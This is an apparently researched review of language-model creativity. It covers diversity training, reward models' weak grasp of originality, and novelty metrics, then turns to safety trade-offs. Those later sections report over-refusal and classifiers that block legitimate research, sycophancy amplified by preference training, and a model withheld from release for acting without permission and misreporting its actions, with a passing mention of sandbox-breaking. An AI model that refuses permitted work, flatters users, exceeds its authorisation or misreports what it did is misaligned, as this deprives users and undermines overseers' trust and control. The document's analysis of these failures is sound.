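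The answers' average distance from those of the original model rose steadily, from 25.6 to 33.5 on a scale of 0 to 100, but the answers also became more like one another. With 64 answers per prompt, quality fell from 77.3 to 69.1 out of 100, and the number of distinct ideas fell from 33.4 to 24.5. New typical answers had replaced the old ones, much as the paradox predicts.

Direct training can still be useful despite the paradox, because a reward can fall as an idea becomes common. Under DARLING, an idea that the model gives with probability p receives, on average, 1 − p of the full reward for distinctness. An idea therefore loses most of its reward if it comes to dominate the model's output. But a model that gives ten ideas equally often already receives 90 per cent of the maximum, so an eleventh would add little. This kind of reward is therefore much better at protecting against collapse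 than at encouraging a continuing supply of new ideas.

A model may also learn something more general than the idea that earned the reward. If it is rewarded for many unusual metaphors, it may learn to use concrete images as well as to repeat those metaphors. CrPO's automatic scores also improved on poems and sentence completion, which its training data did not include, so at least some of what it learned carried over to new tasks.

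The experiment also doesn't measure the loss of novelty directly. Albalak and colleagues compared answers with a fixed set from before training, so an idea kept its novelty score no matter how often the trained model repeated it. They suggest future tests could compare each answer with everything the model has produced so far.

### Training a second model to suggest a direction

Albalak and colleagues instead leave the answering model unchanged and train a second model to write a short hint, or primer, for each prompt. One prompt was about what a time traveller first notices in a new era. Without a primer, the model described an iridescent sky and floating platforms. With a primer that suggested choosing a single object that shouldn't exist in that era, it described an obsidian tablet threaded with strands of metal.

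During training, the second model writes eight primers for each prompt, and the answering model writes eight answers with each primer. A primer gets a high reward if its answers are good and differ from the original model's answers, from one another, and from the answers written with other primers. The reward also depends on how specific and varied the primers are. It is the product of all these scores, so a primer that leads to bad answers gets a low reward even if those answers are unusual.

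The researchers tested the method on 100 prompts from NoveltyBench, with 64 answers to each. They discarded any answer that fell below a threshold for quality or novelty, then counted the distinct ideas that remained. All three trained methods in the table had an explicit reward for novelty.

| Method | Quality (out of 100) | Diversity (out of 100) | Novel, good and distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
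| Original model | 90.5 | 12.3 | not applicable |
| Untrained primer model | 91.7 | 20.6 | 4.5 |
| Diversified GRPO | 77.3 | 34.0 | 7.6 |
| DARLING | 88.4 | 18.0 | 16.4 |
| Trained primer model | 85.7 | 33.4 | 22.8 |

The trained primer model was about as diverse as Diversified GRPO and scored more than eight points higher on quality, so it clearly improved the tradeoff between diversity and quality relative to that method. DARLING kept more quality but had much less diversity, so we can't rank it against priming from these two columns alone. Albalak and colleagues therefore varied both thresholds across their full range, and priming still came first on the combined measures. But priming's extra variety came with quality nearly five points lower than the original model's.

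It is less clear that priming succeeded because it avoided the paradox. Each of its 64 answers used a different primer, and varied prompts tend to produce varied answers. Even the untrained primer model raised diversity from 12.3 to 20.6 without reducing quality. The models trained with Diversified GRPO and DARLING also worked well as primer models without being trained for it. Part of the advantage therefore comes from writing in two steps.

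The paradox could also arise with the primers. Training rewards successful primers in much the same way as direct training rewards successful answers, so the second model might end up producing only a few kinds of primer. Rewarding varied primers works against this, but direct methods can also reward varied answers.

The primer model also worked with larger models that it had never trained with. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the average number of distinct ideas in 64 answers rose from 2.8 to 28.5, and quality rose from 90.2 to 94.3. This is the study's best evidence that variety and quality can improve together. A simpler method might have produced some of that variety, since asking a model for several different answers already helps a good deal.

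All of these scores are automatic, with no human judges. The model that scored quality used a marking scheme that included surprise, so the quality score partly measures novelty. Priming takes longer than answering directly, and it can't supply knowledge or skill that the answering model lacks.

### A cost in usefulness and accuracy

Human ratings are less encouraging in *CreativityNeuro*, which makes a model's answers more original without further training. It runs the model on contrasting instructions, such as "Surprise me" and "Be precise", finds the weights that matter most for the first kind but not for the second, and makes those weights larger.

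The researchers tried this on six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and 720 people rated the outputs of this method and a rival one. The models' suggestions of unusual uses for everyday objects became an average of 0.36 standard deviations more original and 0.43 more surprising, but also less useful.

Before the change, originality was already negatively correlated with usefulness, and surprise even more strongly so (−0.64). The gain on all three measures together could have been due to chance, so the study shows movement along the trade-off curve but doesn't establish whether the curve itself moved.

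The models' accuracy also fell, by an average of 3.1 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The researchers tried to prevent this by leaving alone any weights that were also important for MMLU questions, but accuracy fell by a further 0.7 points. They conclude that the same weights contribute to both originality and factual reasoning, though they acknowledge that their way of finding important weights could have produced this result. If they are right, it may be easier to generate ideas in one step and check them in another than to get originality and accuracy from a single answer.

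## Can raters and reward models recognise good novel work?

Training a model for originality and generating ideas and then checking them both require a judge that can recognise a good new idea. If the judge can't tell an original story from a merely competent one, training can't reliably favour the original. Most of the evidence about judges comes from creative writing, where there is no answer key and expert and lay readers often disagree.

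### Expert and lay readers

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. Both worked from the same brief, which contained 20 excerpts by a prize-winning author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what happens in one passage. Each writer and model then wrote a version of that passage in the author's style, in up to 450 words. The study covered 50 authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang.

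The same 28 writers compared pairs of excerpts, one by a person and one by a model, without knowing which was which, and never judged their own work. Another 516 college-educated readers with no special training in writing made the same comparisons. In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded, worked only from the brief. In the second, the model excerpts came from copies of GPT-4o, each fine-tuned on the complete works of one author. The table shows how often readers chose the model's excerpt.

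| Readers | Prompted: closer to the author's style | Prompted: better written | Fine-tuned: closer to the author's style | Fine-tuned: better written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| Lay readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. The experts' 58 per cent, for example, appears as 1.87, which is the odds of choosing the model's excerpt divided by the odds of choosing the human one. The percentages for the prompted models are converted from odds ratios in the same way.

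Experts rejected the prompted models' prose about three-quarters of the time, while lay readers slightly preferred it. A developer who collected only lay judgements would therefore train the model towards prose that experts dislike, and preference training would tend to amplify the lay readers' slight preference.

Experts also agreed with one another much more than lay readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement about the quality of the prompted excerpts was 0.41 among experts and 0.08 among lay readers. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low figure to lay readers' varied tastes. If they are right, pooling lay ratings into one reward discards most of what those readers want.

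Clichés were part of what put the experts off. A program for detecting machine-written text flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The more confident the program was that a machine had written an excerpt, the less the experts liked it. The density of clichés accounted for only about 16 per cent of that link.

### What the fine-tuned models had learned

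The improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and colleagues bought the books of 30 living authors and cut them into short passages. They had GPT-4o describe the contents of each passage, then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the original passages. This training used no comparisons between outputs and no reward model.

People's judgement still influenced the result, because editors had chosen to publish these books and juries had given their authors prizes. But their choices determined which examples the model imitated, whereas preference training would have scored the model's own attempts. The experiment shows that a model's clichéd default style is reversible, but it doesn't show what a base model would have done with the same books, because GPT-4o had already been through preference training.

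It is much weaker evidence that the models were original. The brief supplied the events of each passage, so neither the writers nor the models had to invent a plot. Readers who judged style were asked which excerpt was closer to the author's own work, so a model could win only by staying close to that work. The human writers were also imitating someone else, which may not be what they do best. Each fine-tuned model contributed only one excerpt, which is too few to show how varied its work would be.

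Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that the task goes beyond imitation because it still requires choices of words, syntax, voice and framing. They left the passages the briefs were based on out of the training data, and when they checked the output for copying, they found no verbatim repetition of the books and little overlap with the original passages. So the sentences were new, and experts slightly preferred them to the work of trained writers. These results don't show whether a model could sustain that over a whole novel, or develop a style that no author already had.

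### Reward models and model judges

Expert readers are too expensive to score the millions of outputs a training run may produce, so developers use reward models or ask a language model to judge. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested both on 2,480 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. They treated the story with more upvotes as the better one. They kept only pairs in which that story was posted later, so that it hadn't won by having more time to collect votes.

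The best general-purpose judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the readers on 73 per cent of pairs. Reward models trained on 43,827 other pairs from the forum reached 78 per cent, so a reward model can learn a good deal about a particular community's taste. That taste seems to include novelty. When the researchers read 50 of the pairs, they noticed that the winning stories often had an unexpected twist or surprising humour.

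The reward models did less well on stories by machines. Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and used a trained reward model to pick the best and worst. When 46 people compared these, they chose the story it had picked as best 57 per cent of the time and the one it had picked as worst 41 per cent. Some drop was likely, because one reader's choice is noisier than a total of upvotes. But 57 per cent is still a poor result, because the best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance.

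Ying, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced a harder test, WritingPreferenceBench, in *Beyond Correctness*. It has 1,800 pairs of texts by language models, 1,200 in English and 600 in Chinese, all without serious errors of grammar or fact. Trained annotators scored each text from 0 to 3, where 3 meant original and publishable and 2 meant competent but predictable. In the typical English pair, the better text scored 3 and the other 2, so the test comes close to measuring whether a judge can recognise originality in competent prose.

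Four standard reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. This average is approximate, because two of the models have almost identical English scores in every genre, which may be a copying error. Fourteen general-purpose models acting as judges averaged 53.9 per cent. Ying and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly learn to detect errors, and have little basis for choosing between texts without them.

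This reading is plausible, but the test has weaknesses. The texts were supposed to be matched for length, but the lengths of the preferred English texts varied three times as much as those of the rejected ones, so the matching was loose. It is also unclear what the marks measured. *Beyond Correctness* describes one overall mark for each text, while *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, describes separate marks for creativity, style and emotional resonance. If there was only one mark, the test could not distinguish a judge that missed originality from one that missed style.

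The two tests also give conflicting results on whether judges should write out their reasoning first. Ying and colleagues report that reward models that do so reach 81.8 per cent, but that is one model's score in English. The other two scored between 50 and 63 per cent. In *LitBench*, written reasoning lowered accuracy from 78 to 72 per cent.

Some judges did worse than guessing on particular genres. On English scripts, 13 of the 14 general-purpose models scored below 50 per cent, which is about what guessing would score, and the average was about 32 per cent. These models therefore seem to share a bias towards something the annotators disliked. Most of the scores are multiples of 1/23, which suggests that they are based on only 23 pairs.

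Bias towards length is better documented. In the Reddit data, the longer story won 65 per cent of the time before Fein and colleagues balanced the pairs. A reward model trained on the unbalanced pairs strongly preferred the longer story in most cases. Typicality bias may work similarly if raters' taste for familiar wording passes into the reward model.

If a judge couldn't recognise originality and always gave an original story and a predictable one the same score, original stories would stay rare but wouldn't become rarer. In practice, two scores are almost never exactly equal, and training can magnify small differences that have nothing to do with quality.

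### Rare wording

A program can measure novelty without relying on a judge's taste by counting how many of a text's n-grams are rare or missing in a large corpus. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025) checked this measure against 8,618 judgements of individual expressions by 26 professional writers, who read passages closely. Half of the passages in the main study came from New Yorker fiction, and the rest from two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2.

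For each expression, the writers said whether it made sense by itself, whether it made sense in the passage, and whether it was novel. The researchers counted it as creative if the answer was yes to all three. Among the quarter of expressions with the rarest wording, about 91 per cent of judgements were "not creative".

That figure needs context, because the writers called only 7 per cent of all the expressions novel, so any method of picking phrases would mostly pick uncreative ones. Rare wording did help to predict creativity. An increase of one standard deviation in rarity roughly doubled the odds that a writer would find an expression creative. But rarity is a poor filter, and it also misses good phrases. A quarter of the creative expressions used more common wording than average. One was "That's the bottom of the heart, where blood gathers", which a writer admired for its foreshadowing,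 an effect that depends on the story around it.

Rare wording also affected fit differently in human and model writing. In the New Yorker passages, expressions with rare wording fitted their context as well as any others. In OLMo's passages, the odds that an expression fitted fell by about 16 per cent with each standard deviation of rarity, and in those of the larger OLMo-2 they fell by about 38 per cent. So the conflict between unusual wording and fit isn't built into writing fiction, since good writers seem to avoid it.

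A smaller follow-up used five passages each from GPT-5 and Claude 4.1. The odds that an expression in them was creative were about half those for human writing. GPT-5's failures included a description of a prayer said "in a whisper that embarrassed the chairs". Newer models may do better.

Saakyan and colleagues also tested whether language models could make these judgements. The leading models did much better than chance, but they had particular trouble spotting expressions that didn't fit their context. A model trained to score well with a judge that has this weakness could learn to write strained metaphors like the one about the chairs.

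### Scoring originality and quality together

Padmakumar and colleagues combine novelty and quality into one score using the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), so that neither can make up for the absence of the other. They measure novelty as the share of unseen n-grams and quality as a model judge's score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Output | Originality | Quality | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
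|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous poem, slightly altered | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| Near-nonsense | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Decent new poem | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The three invented examples have nearly the same ordinary average, but the third has a clearly higher harmonic mean. The combined score is still only as reliable as the measures it combines, and originality depends heavily on the length of the n-grams. Lines of poetry by OLMo-7B-Instruct, a post-trained model, scored 40 per cent for originality with 4-grams and 87 per cent with 6-grams.

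The same model's results also show how the score can mislead. Its poetry scored higher than the human-written lines in the dataset, although the quality marks were almost equal (0.62 and 0.63). The whole advantage came from originality, because only 19 per cent of the human lines' n-grams of length four were absent from the training data. Even at length six, more than half of the human lines' n-grams occurred there. Sequences that long rarely recur by accident, so some of the poems were probably in the training data. A line that was original when the poet wrote it may now score close to zero for originality because people have copied it so often.

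### Are constraint and creativity opposed?

These measures add or multiply originality and fit as separate qualities. Zou and Xu (2026), in *Calibrated Surprise*, argue that in good writing both qualities have the same source. On their account, a good choice is one that readers would hardly ever predict in general, but that the work's character, plot, diction and theme make almost inevitable.

Their main example is a scene in the film *L.A. Confidential*. A detective called Ed insults a woman in a bar because he takes her for a prostitute who has had surgery to look like a film star, but she is the star herself. Few viewers see this coming, but the film has prepared for it by introducing a prostitution ring that trades in lookalikes and showing that Ed knows nothing about Hollywood. His partner recognises the star but says nothing, because he enjoys watching a public scene.

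Zou and Xu measure this with mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y). H(X) is the average surprise of a choice to someone who doesn't know the work, and H(X|Y) is the average surprise that remains once the work's constraints are known. Suppose a plot turn has a probability of 1 in 1,000 without the story and 1 in 2 with it. Its surprise falls from about 10 bits to 1, so the story accounts for about 9 bits. A cliché with a probability of 1 in 2 with or without the story scores 0, and so does a random event that stays at 1 in 1,000. The measure can therefore distinguish a surprise that the story sets up from noise, which n-gram counts can't do.

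They also claim that enough constraints automatically make a choice surprising. If each of four independent constraints rules out 80 per cent of the options, only 0.16 per cent survive, and Zou and Xu infer that the survivors must be improbable in general. This doesn't follow, because the options aren't equally likely to begin with. If a thirsty character is holding a glass of water, drinking it may satisfy every constraint and still be what every reader expects.

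To test the theory, they took 20 passages from published fiction and had an experienced writer make each one more formulaic. They then used a small language model, Qwen1.5-7B, to measure how surprising each version was with and without the preceding text. The original had higher mutual information in all 20 pairs, averaging 0.69 bits per token against 0.32 for the formulaic version.

The result supports the part of the theory about fit more than the part about rarity. Without the preceding text, the original was less surprising than the weakened version in 10 of the 20 pairs. Even with the preceding text, the authors' choices were not close to inevitable, since the originals averaged about 3.6 bits per token, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 12 equally likely tokens. A simpler explanation for the difference is that the original author wrote the preceding pages, so a rewrite by anyone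 else might fit them less well, even if it was just as good. Comparing the originals with equally good rewrites would test this.

The theory is still useful for thinking about constraint, even if its mathematical claims are too strong. The model suggested a pan rack for the old bicycle wheel eight times out of ten, and a bean frame only once. If the user adds that the ceiling is too low to hang anything from, the pan rack is no longer acceptable and the bean frame is the best remaining answer. The constraint reduces diversity, because it leaves one good idea instead of two, but it increases novelty, because the answer is now further from the model's usual one.

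A rule against saying anything that might offend applies to every request in the same way. Because it contains no information about any one request, it rules out some answers without pointing towards a better one. Chomsky and colleagues wrote of balancing creativity with constraint, which makes the two sound opposed. That is a reasonable description of a blanket rule, but a poor one of the constraints that come from a particular story or problem.

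### Quality on unusual requests

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, found some support for the idea that constraints can lead to novelty. They compared 15 benchmarks by the share of four-word sequences in the requests and answers that were absent from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Benchmarks that add restrictions to a task tended to have a higher share of unseen sequences in both. Unseen sequences are a weak sign of originality and don't show that the answers were good, but this is the pattern we would expect if restrictions exclude the usual answers.

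Their main proposal is to measure creativity by the quality of a model's answers to the most unusual requests in an existing benchmark. Suppose model P averages 8 out of 10 over a whole benchmark but only 4 on the most unusual fifth of the requests, while model Q averages 7 overall and 6 on that fifth. P ranks first by overall average, but Q ranks first by the proposed measure. They reason that if creativity is novelty multiplied by quality, an extra point of quality counts three times as much on a request with novelty 0.9 as on one with novelty 0.3.

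Wang and colleagues ranked 26 open models in this way and compared the results with the creative-writing ranking on LM Arena, a website where people vote between answers from different models. Rankings based on more unusual requests agreed better with the votes. They also tested several methods for making models more creative. Most made the answers more novel but did not consistently improve their quality on unusual requests.

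This approach saves work by reusing existing benchmarks, but it doesn't measure how original a particular model's answer is. Each request gets one novelty score, based on its wording and on the average answer from all the models, so a model can do well by giving a competent, predictable answer to a strange request. A reward model in the Skywork series provides the quality scores for writing. Ying and colleagues tested two earlier models from that series, which scored 53 and 47 per cent on English writing. The agreement with LM Arena is some reassurance, but LM Arena's votes come from the public, so a matching ranking may reflect lay taste more than expert judgement.

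## How reliably acceptable are trained models, and what does restraint cost?

One answer that helps someone make a weapon could do a great deal of harm, while a judge who underrates an original story does little. Models therefore have to follow moral and social norms much more reliably than they have to write well. Developers can make a model safer by making it more cautious, but it then refuses more harmless requests. More recently, they have tried to reduce harmful answers and needless refusals at the same time, and have partly succeeded on ordinary questions.

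### Why a low error rate may not be low enough

A model that gives one bad reply in a thousand will give a million bad replies in a billion. Most users would never see one, but the developer of a popular chatbot is responsible for all of them.

A model overgenerates when it gives an answer it should have withheld (harmful compliance), and undergenerates when it refuses or dilutes an acceptable request (over-refusal). How often each occurs depends partly on what people ask. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, responded harmlessly to 99.78 per cent of the harmful requests in Anthropic's standard test and refused 0.23 per cent of the benign ones. Suppose it received 10 million harmful requests and 50 million harmless ones on equally sensitive subjects. At those rates, it would give 22,000 harmful replies and 115,000 needless refusals, mainly because there are five times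 as many harmless requests.

Tests are also too small to detect rare failures. If a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident only that its error rate is below about one in a thousand. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million trials without a mistake. Even then, we would know little about how often the model fails when users deliberately search for its weaknesses. In a note added to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

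### Harmless but evasive

Anthropic ran into the conflict between the two errors early. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier Anthropic assistant trained on human feedback to be helpful and harmless. It often refused to answer controversial questions, and after one objectionable request it could stay evasive for the rest of the conversation. The paper traces the problem to the crowdworkers who judged the assistant's answers, because they had rewarded evasive responses to harmful requests.

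The crowdworkers' choice makes sense for a single harmful request, since an evasive reply is safe. But a model that learns to be evasive in general becomes less helpful on other requests. As Bai and colleagues point out, an assistant that answered "I don't know" to everything would be harmless but completely useless.

The researchers wanted an assistant that would still refuse unethical requests but would always engage with the user and explain why it refused, so they replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a short list of written principles. In the first stage, the model wrote an answer, criticised it against one of the principles, and revised it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the revisions. In the second stage, a model chose the better of two answers according to a principle, and these choices supplied the training data for harmlessness, while people still judged helpfulness.

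Developers can use written principles to specify that a reasoned refusal is better than a vague one, a preference the crowdworkers' choices had not shown. But a model still has to apply the principles, and it may apply them badly to an unusual request.

Other researchers then built tests for over-refusal. In 2023 Paul Röttger and colleagues published XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones. Some use a violent word innocently, as when a programmer asks how to kill a process. XSTest also has 200 unsafe prompts, because a model that answered everything would otherwise get a perfect score. In 2024 Justin Cui and colleagues built OR-Bench, which has 80,000 prompts. They found that models that rejected more of the toxic prompts generally also refused more of the harmless ones. We would expect this if developers were mostly choosing different cut-offs on similar rankings,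 whereas a better ranking would reduce both errors.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model that must either comply or refuse has to infer the user's intent from the wording of the request. A question about firing circuits for fireworks might come from a licensed display team or from someone building a bomb, and the wording may not show which. When it doesn't, any rule the model follows will either refuse the display team or help the bomb builder.

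*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI changed its training to avoid this guess. The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, is based on whether the answer is safe. When asked about firing circuits, GPT-5 declined to give currents or wire lengths, but it named the relevant safety standards, suggested using the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a checklist for suppliers.

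During reinforcement learning, each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for how well it keeps to the safety policy and another for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two. Helpfulness can be indirect, so a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative also earns credit. Here are four invented answers to a dangerous request:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
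| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| General explanation | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| Explanation with slightly too much detail | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The bare refusal now scores much lower than the general explanation, so training no longer favours it. But the answer with slightly too much detail scores highest. Because the helpfulness and safety scores are multiplied, helpfulness cannot make up for a complete failure of safety, but it can make up for a small one.

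To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects, taken from real use of ChatGPT, and had another model grade the answers. The version with the new training was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe answers were also more helpful, by more than one point on a scale from 1 to 4 for malicious requests.

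That gain is less impressive than it looks, because the scale by definition scores a bare refusal as 1 and safety advice as 2. The new version was also slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the extra failures were probably minor, which would fit a reward that tolerates small violations.

For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers also compared each pair of answers without seeing OpenAI's safety policy. "More helpful" is how often they preferred an answer to the other, and the remaining judgements were ties.

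| Model | Rated safe | More helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled test, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled test, new training | 90% | 53% |
| o3, an earlier OpenAI model with refusal training | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking, with the new training | 90% | 56% |

The controlled test is the better evidence, since GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways. In that test, the new training also cut by a third the share of answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe. These results count against Chomsky and colleagues' claim that developers can only restrict a model crudely, because OpenAI made its model more helpful without making it less safe overall. However, OpenAI was testing its own method, and the reviewers still rated about one answer in ten unsafe. Nobody measured whether the more helpful answers contained any new ideas.

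Other researchers have taken similar approaches. For example, the method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps a model's refusals but steers the model towards adding explanations and constructive alternatives.

### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish results for harmful compliance and over-refusal, but each uses its own prompts and graders, so readers can't use the figures to rank one company's models against the other's. OpenAI uses an automatic grader to measure the share of outputs that are "not unsafe" under its policy, and includes over-refusals in the same standard set of tests. Anthropic reports how often the model responds harmlessly to requests that break its usage policy and, separately, how often it refuses benign requests.

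Anthropic's own models are easier to compare. By Anthropic's figures, the rate of harmful responses fell from 2.73 per cent with Claude Opus 4 to 1.24 per cent with Opus 4.1 and 0.22 per cent with Opus 4.5. Refusals of benign requests rose from 0.13 per cent with Opus 4.1 to 0.23 per cent with Opus 4.5. If the tests stayed much the same, the drop of about one percentage point in harmful responses between those two models was worth the rise of a tenth of a point in refusals of benign requests.

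Models did not become steadily more cautious in 2026. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had high harmless response rates and some of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, which followed in September, reports that the new model also rarely over-refused but had a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

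The trade-off was clearer when models worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. Of the models that Anthropic compared, Opus 5.5 helped most often with benign and dual-use security tasks and refused malicious requests least often. Anthropic ran this test without the additional safeguards it uses in its products. Claude Sonnet 5 had moved the other way in June. Anthropic found that, on coding requests related to cybersecurity, it refused malicious ones much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Both results look like a change in the cut-off for refusing.

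OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely to unsafe requests than GPT-5.6 Sol does and also refuses fewer harmless ones. If so, Astra is better at telling the two apart, at least on the prompts OpenAI used.

Developers restrict what users can get from a model through classifiers as well as refusals. Classifiers are separate programs that look for dangerous requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another one on its answers. They passed suspicious requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the refusal rates above, but the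 classifiers could still affect a lot of people.

Anthropic knew that some of those people had legitimate reasons to ask. When it released Fable 5.1, it said the classifiers would continue to block some benign or borderline uses "out of an abundance of caution". In November, it reported about 55 per cent fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026). It also said the safeguards were as robust as before. If both statements are right, and people were making similar requests, more than half of the earlier blocks had prevented little harm.

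That month OpenAI introduced stricter cyber safeguards of its own on GPT-6.2 and warned that they might constrain some vulnerability research and security testing, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026).

This kind of caution can reduce useful novelty as well as convenience. Fable's classifiers still block most biology research tasks, so a biologist without special access gets answers from an older model. New ideas are especially valuable in research, but a researcher's questions can closely resemble those of someone who wants to cause harm.

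### Restraint in fiction

A story may need a character who lies, threatens or manipulates, but safety training discourages models from doing these things themselves. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well leading models play characters from across the moral spectrum. The models played benevolent characters well but were consistently less faithful to antagonists, and they had the most trouble portraying deceit, manipulation and selfishness. A model's general conversational skill poorly predicted how well it played villains.

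The researchers attribute this to a conflict with safety training. They are probably partly right, since that training rewards honesty and helpfulness, and a good villain often needs the opposite qualities. But a convincing manipulator is also hard to write, because she has to mislead another character without losing the reader. Comparing the same model before and after safety training would show how much of the weakness it causes.

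A test of refusals would miss this loss. Suppose a writer asks for a scene in which a man slowly persuades his sister to sign away her house, and the model has him shout at her instead. The test records no over-refusal because the model complied, but the writer doesn't get the scene she asked for. The restraint also protects nobody, since the sister he would deceive is fictional.

Models may also avoid unhappy stories even when the request doesn't involve a villain. Yufei Tian and colleagues found in 2024 that stories by language models were uniformly positive and lacked tension, while human stories were more suspenseful and more varied in structure. Those models are now old, and the cause may be raters' preference for cheerful stories rather than safety training. A writer can ask for a sad ending, but a plain request still usually produces a narrower range of stories than people write.

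### When people prefer the wrong answer

Training for acceptability can make answers less useful. Preference training can also make answers less acceptable if people prefer answers that are bad for them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their worse ideas. It began to withdraw the update three days later. By its own account, it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and this weakened another reward that had limited the flattery. Users who tried the update before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

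Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, affirming what the user believes even when it conflicts with the facts or with sound judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when preference training increases it. They start from the formula for ideal preference training, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(r/β). If a user states a false belief, training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for answers that agree with her than for answers that correct her.

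Suppose a model agrees with a false claim 20 per cent of the time before preference training, and raters prefer agreement to correction by 55 to 45. If all agreeing answers earn one reward, all correcting answers earn another, and β is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (55/45)^10, or about 7.4. The model then agrees about 65 per cent of the time. With the same raters, a model that was more confident of the facts and agreed only 1 per cent of the time before training would agree about 7 per cent of the time afterwards.

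Strong training can also reverse the effect of weak training. Suppose every correction gets a reward of 1, while 99 in 100 agreeing answers get 0 and the other, which is unusually charming, gets 2. Weaker training, at β = 1, multiplies the odds of agreement by about 0.4. Stronger training, at β = 0.1, multiplies them by about 220, because the exponential gives far more weight to the charming answer. A developer who tried only the weaker training would see sycophancy fall and could miss that stronger training increases it.

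Shapira and colleagues then measured how often publicly available reward models score agreement with the user above correction. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's first reply. For each question, they generated and scored 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average.

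They also generated several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on the questions where agreeing with the user got a higher reward and fell on the others. So preference training doesn't have to make a model sycophantic, and on most of these questions the truthful answer got the higher reward. But a model trained with RLHF still agreed with users' mistakes more often than the corresponding model with only supervised fine-tuning.

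Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because she is likely to believe the mistake in the prompt. The GPT-4o update fits this conjecture, since ChatGPT's users rate answers to their own prompts, but one case isn't enough to confirm it.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example with the 55 to 45 preference, a penalty of about 0.2 would cancel the raters' bias and keep agreement at 20 per cent. They prove that the right penalty prevents any increase in sycophancy while changing the result of ordinary training as little as possible. They have not tested the penalty in training, and it requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which people often express indirectly. The penalty also doesn't remove the sycophancy that the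 model had at the start.

Correcting sycophancy can presumably also go too far. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but has a reservation about what it calls "wet blanket" responses.

### Models that act

A model that can use tools may send messages, change files or run programs, so an unacceptable output can do damage before anyone reads it. To be acceptable, the model's actions must also stay within the task the user authorised, because an action can be useful and harmless without being permitted.

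In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably meet this standard in internal tests. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it sometimes acted without asking the user for permission, or relied on external tools when that might be unsafe. It also did not always report its actions accurately, which makes the other failures harder to catch.

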